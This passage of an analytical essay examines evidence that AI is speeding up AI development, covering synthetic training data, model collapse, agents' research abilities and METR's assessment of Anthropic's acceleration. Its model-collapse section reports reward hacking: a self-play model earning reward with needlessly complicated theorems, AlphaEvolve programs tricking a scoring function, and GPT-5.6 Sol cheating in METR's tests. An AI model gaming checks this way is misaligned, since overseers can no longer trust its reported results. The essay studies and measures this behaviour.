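The models' weights don't change during these runs. An agent keeps what it has learned in its context (the text it can currently draw on) and in the files it saves. This is still useful learning. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six fresh two-hour attempts. But a new run without those files starts from scratch. The records might make excellent training data for a later model, but Zhu and colleagues measured agents at work and didn't train a model on them, so EdgeBench supports the premise only indirectly.

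They also claim that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months, which sounds like a faster version of Ray's Law. They measured speed as points gained in the first two hours, on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same. That gain grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The choice of tasks may explain part of the trend, and the trend can't continue for long because gains are capped at 100 points.

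### Model collapse

A serious objection is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. If each model trains on the output of earlier models, later ones gradually lose the variety of the original data. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the problem also affects larger models and that even a small share of synthetic text can cause it.

Suppose, for example, that a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 human sentences, and a model reproduces that rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 sentences for its successor, the chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences would have no examples of the phrase to learn from, and neither would any model after it. Over successive generations, rare phrases would disappear while common ones survived.

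The usual reply is that developers can keep the human data when they add synthetic data, and can use checkers to remove false proofs and broken programs before training. Keeping the human data would leave the phrase in the example available to every later model, although its share of the data would shrink if developers kept adding synthetic text.

The results since 2024 partly support the reply. The models of Zhao and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues both improved on outside tests while practising on tasks the models had made themselves. But a checker can only establish that an answer is right, not that the question was worth asking, so the tasks can still become less varied.

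In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model wrote theorems and another tried to prove them. Every step was checked by Lean, a language for formal proofs that is about as reliable a checker as any. The aim was to build up to a fixed set of 3,323 harder problems. Over a long run, the copy that wrote the theorems still learned to earn its reward with needlessly complicated ones. More than 80% of them eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", and they helped little with the target problems.

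Bailey and colleagues then added a third copy, which kept the new theorems useful by scoring each one for clarity and relevance to a target problem. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had trained on those problems and made about 1,600 attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues project that the method's success rate will still level off, but at a value 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning without the extra theorems.

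Other systems have had similar trouble. When Wei and colleagues just asked their model to plant bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that models produce repetitive tasks unless someone specifies details such as the subject, and that self-play often stalls near the limits of the model's existing knowledge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a systematic study that found that collapse is the default when developers fail to control either what enters the training set or what ties the rewards to reality.

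Developers can therefore avoid collapse, but people still do some of the work this takes. Bailey and colleagues wrote the third copy's instructions by reading generated theorems, identifying flaws and revising the instructions to penalise those flaws.

Programs can also fool the checkers that score them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve programs that returned an unexpected type of value and so tricked the scoring function into giving them a high score. A model trained on such a record would learn the trick, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests shows that this is a real concern. Wei and colleagues restore the original test files before scoring a repair, and erase the project's history so the model can't look up the answer.

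### The cost of an experiment

Bailey and colleagues' main run involved 6.3 million attempts. A robotic laboratory that carried out 1,000 experiments a day would need about 17 years to do as many, and it would also use up materials. More computer chips speed up software experiments by letting many run at once, but they don't make cells grow or chemicals react faster.

But each physical result may be more useful. A measurement of a new material can contain information found in no existing text or program, whereas most of those 6.3 million attempts were further tries at the same few thousand problems. Simulators are a fast compromise, but a model that learns from one also learns its errors.

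Using recorded measurements is another compromise. In one EdgeBench task, an agent used data from the LIGO detectors to reconstruct the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours. Only 27 of them raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point, but together they raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. The agent could make so many unsuccessful attempts because the measurements already existed. It would have needed new data to test an idea that it couldn't check against them.

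Software experiments also use computing resources. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, every evaluation has a fixed time limit, so the computing used for checking grows in proportion to the number of language model calls. Checking a short proof takes little computing, but testing a new way to train large models may require training one.

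### Where the premise holds

The premise that automated experimenters can enlarge training sets holds best for programming, formal mathematics, algorithm design, and games with clear rules. It probably also holds for engineering problems with accurate simulators. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) likewise says that systems like AlphaEvolve can work only in fields that have an evaluator. This fits measurements of AI progress, which has accelerated most clearly in programming and mathematics.

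Automated experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science can in principle supply training data, because instruments are very good for checking results. But new data will arrive only as fast as laboratories can run experiments, so doubling the amount every seven months would require laboratories to double their output at the same rate.

Law, management and philosophy have no comparable checker. One AI system can grade another's work, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that the judge's competence limits the quality of the reward. People can write detailed marking schemes, as they did for EdgeBench's office tasks, but that brings back the human labour that automated experiments were supposed to replace.

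Practice in one field might still help in another. Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics after practising only on programs, while coding models trained on curated problems gained an average of 0.65. The premise would hold far more widely if skills spread as easily from programming to management, but this result doesn't show that they do, because mathematics problems have definite answers too.

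## What AI agents now do in AI research

AI agents can now do most of the coding in AI research, and they can beat skilled people at improving a score that people have chosen. They are much worse at choosing questions and at recognising when an answer isn't good enough. The premise that agents can improve successor models therefore holds for only part of the work.

A research project in AI has roughly five stages. Agents have got much further with some than with others:

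| Stage | How far agents do it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | People still do nearly all of it |
| Designing experiments | Well when there is a score to improve, poorly when there isn't |
| Writing code | Most of it, at least at Anthropic |
| Running and debugging | For days at a time with little help |
| Judging results | They find many flaws but often respond badly to them |

Usage data from OpenAI fit this pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the text output of its researchers' agents by type of work. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, especially technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The amount of text is an imperfect measure, because a decision takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also says people still set its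 research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Writing and running the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remaining code includes lines that other software generated. But the figure counts lines, so it gives more weight to a long-winded program than a concise one, and very little to a single line that a person thought hard about.

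Code can also work without being good enough to keep. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a small experiment in mid-2025 in which an agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. A year later, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as their own, though some disagreed.

Agents have also taken over much of the debugging. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two or three days.

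OpenAI has evidence that doesn't depend on such estimates. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of its main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI doesn't know of any other channel where people started answering those questions instead.

### Improving a score that people have set

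In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, let a coding agent work for two days on a program that trains a small language model. In this system, which he called autoresearch, the agent had one file to edit, one score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that made training faster.

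Karpathy then applied the same 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. This check was important because changes that suit one tiny model may do nothing for another. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, an 11% gain is about five weeks of progress. But Karpathy didn't show that the gain would carry over to leading models, whose training code is far longer than the 630 lines his agent worked on. The agent was also improving a much weaker model rather than itself.

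Critics replied that this was mostly AutoML, the automated search for better model designs and settings that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods he had in mind were far weaker than his agent, which could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. The experimental loop is therefore not new, but the agent can try changes that nobody listed in advance.

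Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

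The speed-up's rise from 3 to 52 is just over four doublings, or one every 2.7 months, much faster than Ray's Law. But the possible speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training, where engineers have already removed much of the waste. Claude clearly did better than a person working on the same code, which is a more informative comparison.

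Anthropic's most ambitious example is a research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected result was the weak model's own performance, and the highest was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these results in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined agent time and $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

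This goes well beyond making code faster, but the agents worked far longer than the people did. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have spent about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Anthropic calls the project open-ended, but the agents always had a score to check whether they were making progress.

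### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such a number. The test questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables given to a model no longer resemble the data it learned from.

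For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, a budget for graphics processors and full access to the web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing processors, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People helped only with practical matters, such as fixing a bug in the agent software, extending the deadline and asking for a more readable draft. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators, because nine of the 11 who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

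The agents also began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the original authors' first ideas. They tested these on small datasets, many artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on the hypotheses too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

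The AI reviewers had pointed out many of these weaknesses. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but they needed a new approach. In both runs, they had spent less than half of their $3,000 when they finished, so they had money left to try one.

A reliable AI reviewer would let developers train agents on research that software can't otherwise check. This test can't show that the reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

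Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found more realistic data, but its experiments were also too small and made no new contribution. It had the opposite problem with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, before properly developing its best idea.

Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company limits what it can do in frontier AI research. They also couldn't test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out later. Still, the reviews describe such basic faults that bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections.

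Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

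Anthropic has tried to measure judgement on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

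The improvement is encouraging, but Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The 51% and 64% figures also come from so few cases that sampling error alone could move them by about eight points in either direction.

### Claude "leads" a quarter of the work

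*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the fifth, "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

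Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above. Close human direction was still the most common arrangement, and Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having its own models rate Claude's work.

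The rise in the index may also look more sudden than the underlying change. Suppose Claude went from doing slightly less than "most" of each task to slightly more on a quarter of the work. The share it leads would jump from zero to 25%, although people would be doing almost as much as before. The index also doesn't directly measure how fast the work gets done, because the tasks that people still do can delay everything else.

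### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take an expert several days. The definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how much help people can give.

In OpenAI's own data from six months of 2026, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure excludes failed tasks, so it understates how often an agent couldn't finish alone. But one short correction counts as an intervention, and someone who spends five minutes supervising a day's work still saves a lot of time.

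Naam reported that agents working without any help had a 15-minute horizon at an 80% success rate, and that horizon wasn't growing. Three working days are 96 times as long. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Both accounts could be true if success rates rose only when people helped the agents.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked less total time than people. Researchers now use agents heavily, but research output may not have grown in proportion, because an agent can spend a full workday on an approach that a good researcher would have dropped within an hour.

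### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Much of the evidence that AI speeds up research, including Anthropic's staff polls, comes from people's estimates of how long work would have taken without AI. METR tested such estimates in a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it was making them faster.

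Random assignment matters because people normally use AI on the tasks that suit it. If those tasks are also easier, AI will seem to save time even when it doesn't. In the trial, random assignment made the two groups of tasks similar on average, so METR could compare how long they took.

METR's trial tested developers using early-2025 tools on software they knew well, so it doesn't show that AI slows down research at AI companies. Tasks took longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The trial does show that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, possibly because work feels faster when it takes less effort.

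Estimates can also mislead because AI changes which work people do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents it as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the estimate doesn't mean the company saved four years of labour.

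METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR published the results but called them unreliable:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
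| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include the possibility of no change. The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

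In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, three of them would take two hours each and the other seven would take nine hours each, so the total would fall from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps the three tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 10%.

Other problems were harder to correct for. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while they waited, so METR couldn't measure the time for each task properly. Others were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

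### How much depends on judgement

Anthropic argues that agents could greatly speed up AI progress even if they never develop good research judgement. In its view, major new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the open-ended research they tested may not be needed for faster progress. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks.

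This argument is good when experiments take little time and computing power. Karpathy's agent could run 680 experiments that led nowhere because each took only a few minutes. A company that tests ideas by training large models can't run that many failed experiments, so someone has to predict which few ideas deserve a full test. Karpathy's answer is to try ideas on small models and move the best ones to larger and larger models. That works only if results on small models carry over to large ones, and the results from Anthropic's agents in their supervision project didn't fully carry over.

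Agents can therefore help improve models by testing ideas and making known methods faster. The experiments so far don't show them choosing an important question on their own and finding an answer that improves a leading model. Until they can do that, a company's gains from using thousands of agents will depend heavily on the ideas its researchers give them.

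## Whether AI has already sped up AI development

AI has probably already sped up AI development at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and attributes most of the speedup to AI. But outsiders can check only a small part of the evidence, and one year of faster progress doesn't show that AI could keep speeding up AI development without more people and chips.

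The estimate comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Lines of code and the share of work that Claude leads describe how the company does its research. METR tried to measure how fast the models were improving as a result.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, headcounts, and figures for training compute and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

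This was far more access than outside researchers usually get, but METR still depended on Anthropic. Two of its researchers collected much of the data, helped to analyse it and commented on the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that Anthropic denied a small number of METR's requests for data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

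Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to state whether its findings depended on the removed material.

The public version does include results for three models that nobody outside Anthropic can use, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. These results matter because a company's best model can be months ahead of anything it sells, so a chart of released models may not show a recent change of pace.

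### What grew 1.9 times as fast

Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the same statistical method. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the Epoch index, explains that Anthropic includes results from its internal benchmarks as well as public ones. This gives the company more tests that are hard enough for its newest models, but it also means outsiders can't reproduce the scores.

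METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models gained about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before.

Although the index has no true zero, one rate of increase can be twice another. Water that warms by two degrees a minute is warming twice as fast as water that warms by one, whether the degrees are Celsius or Fahrenheit. The acceleration factor therefore avoids one of the main problems with Ray's Law. It still assumes that a step at the top of the index represents as much progress as a step lower down, which Lewis disputes.

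In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old rate. Anthropic had put the factor at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks), and Mowshowitz says the rise to 1.9 came from the newer unreleased models.

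METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval from the index. Most of the project's staff think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The wider range makes sense because a confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index itself is a poor guide, and because some team members disagreed about how to read the evidence.

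### Why METR credits AI

METR, which had Anthropic's figures, is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in computing, which would be the simplest explanation. Anthropic used more training compute than a year earlier, but it had been using more every year. Steady exponential growth in compute adds about the same number of index points each year, so compute could make the line steeper only if its growth rate increased.

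Under the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year adds about 10 points a year to Epoch AI's index, and software efficiency that triples each year adds about 7. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast through faster compute growth alone, compute would have to grow about 45-fold a year. The conversion is rough, and Anthropic's index may use a different unit, but METR could hardly have missed a change of that size in the company's records.

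This conclusion is about training compute, but a company might also progress faster if it gives its researchers many more chips for experiments, hires a lot of good people, acquires better data or makes a major discovery. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks such causes may have started the acceleration in late 2025 but can't explain why it has lasted.

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace, not 80% of its total progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, which is 40% of the current pace. Without that contribution, the company would still be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. If the true acceleration factor were 1.3, AI's contribution would be less than a fifth of the current pace.

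The 80% is also only a guess about October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large role a year earlier and that AI's share has grown since. Infobae notes that METR considers the number very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

The index began to rise faster at around the time that Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is some evidence that AI has sped up AI development. Researchers also gave METR examples of how they used Claude. One said that Anthropic had found promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", a remark that Rodriguez quotes. This fits the earlier evidence that agents are most useful for running many cheap experiments. But other things also changed in late 2025, so the timing alone can't show that Claude caused the faster rise. Ruling out other causes one by one also works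 only if the list of causes is complete.

Anthropic's staff told METR that Claude still mostly assists human researchers. Rodriguez reports that researchers have seen early signs of Claude doing major research on its own in several parts of the training process. If METR is right about the 80%, AI can speed up research a great deal before it takes over the most important decisions.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

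If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates the required speedup. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

Cotra attributes progress to two sources, more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide all the extra progress. Suppose each source used to add half a unit a year. For total progress to double from one unit a year to two, algorithms must now add one and a half, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had been providing two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the acceleration could be smaller than twofold and AI may not have caused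 all of it.

The next step is from algorithms to labour. Finding better algorithms takes people's time and also compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

research output = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, AI would have to make researchers about four times as productive to double research output, and about nine times as productive to triple it.

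Even that is enough only at first. Ideas get harder to find, and the number of human researchers is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the figure is now about 10 times, though she considers much higher and lower values plausible.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal Slack polls, people who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

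The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra calculated her figure of 10 from METR's doubled pace, so it is what would have to be true if METR were right, not a measurement of productivity. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because gains for individuals don't add up to the same gain for a company. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, developers thought they were faster when they were slower, which is another reason for caution. At most, the polls are consistent with a doubling. If staff had reported a gain of only 20%, it would have been very hard to believe that AI had caused the doubling.

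The assumption of equal weights also matters a lot. If labour counted for only a third of research output, tripling the output would take 27 times as much labour. In that case, either AI has helped far more than even the staff believe, or something else contributed more than METR thinks.

### A jump, a faster trend or catching up

Toby Ord has made the best-known objection to the 1.9 figure. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that when Ord counts this jump separately, he finds that the underlying progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

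Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. On METR's reading, it would rise by about 19 again next year if nothing else changed. On Ord's reading, about five of the 19 points came from the jump, so next year's gain would be closer to 14. It is hard to tell from a single year of data which reading is right. Developers enlarge their training runs in steps, so a step that falls within a short period can make the line look steeper even if compute is growing at its usual long-run rate.

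In the spring, *Over eight months of progress in two* described the jump to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index and asked whether it was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. The three unreleased models help answer this because Anthropic finished training them after Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz thinks the released models alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. They don't rule out Ord's version, which already includes a faster trend of 1.4.

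Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the scores. Rodriguez adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. That is a fair reason for METR not to change its mind, but it can't persuade anyone who wants to check the evidence. Based on public information, I would give 1.4 and 1.9 about equal weight.

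Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other developers' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says this may be because Anthropic started from behind or because its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were. If Anthropic started from behind, some of its faster progress would have come from reaching a level that others had already reached, which is generally easier than advancing the frontier.

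Epoch AI's figures give this objection some support. The best score by any developer rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024 to September 2026, with no obvious bend in October 2025. If AI had doubled the pace of the whole industry, the line should have become steeper. But Epoch AI can score only models it has access to, and developers may differ in how much AI helps them.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the objection against public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced of it. His change of mind is some evidence for the result. However, public data can test only part of the objection, because METR's estimate also uses models that nobody outside Anthropic can examine.

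METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison, just as catching up would.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

The index consists of tasks that software or another model can grade, such as a coding problem with a correct answer. AI might be improving twice as fast on these tasks but at the old rate on messier work. This would fit the other evidence that progress has sped up mainly where software can check the answers.

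METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason, and Chan and Huamani report that it may be overstating the acceleration if messy tasks haven't kept up. But the index could also miss progress, because a test made up of problems with known answers can't fully measure a model's ability to solve new ones. Rodriguez gives METR's example of mathematics, where improvement in benchmark scores hasn't sped up much even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

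Progress limited to well-specified tasks may still be enough for the self-improvement loop, because much of the work of building a model consists of such tasks. But it would be much weaker evidence for Ray's Law as a claim about capabilities in general.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

The redactions are the most serious weakness of the assessment. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he defends them by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

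The second reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, a description of the method would be extremely useful to its competitors. But the redactions also mean that the public has to take METR's word for the most important claims. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions and wants the US Congress to obtain the full report.

METR's judgement deserves some trust because the result went against its staff's expectations. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces the start of the assessment in German, they reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress relies heavily on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in some other input. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, now says he was seriously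 wrong.

Still, the hidden evidence isn't conclusive. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic set a threshold for this kind of acceleration before METR published its results. The threshold is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that ties safety measures to what its models can do. According to Cotra, the threshold has two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

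According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development, by the time it reaches this point. Whether the factor is 1.9 or 2 therefore matters a great deal to the company's safety plans, but no measurement is good enough to tell the two apart.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. In May, METR criticised the evidence for this conclusion as inadequate, though it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* how much of the February report rested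 on material that Anthropic hadn't published.

METR criticized Anthropic for concentrating on whether AI could fully automate research and so overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy.

In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

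Anthropic and METR have put forward these estimates since August:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private figures for that report | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, November, from the index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, November, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

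One of these numbers is a lower limit, and the others depend on the choice of models and methods, so they don't show that acceleration fell in September and then rose again. All of them lie within METR's interval, which extends well above and below 2.

METR also used a slightly different baseline from the policy's. It compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest rate that Anthropic had sustained before AI helped much. If Anthropic once progressed faster than its average from March 2024 to October 2025, the factor under the policy would be lower than METR's. Cotra nevertheless concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

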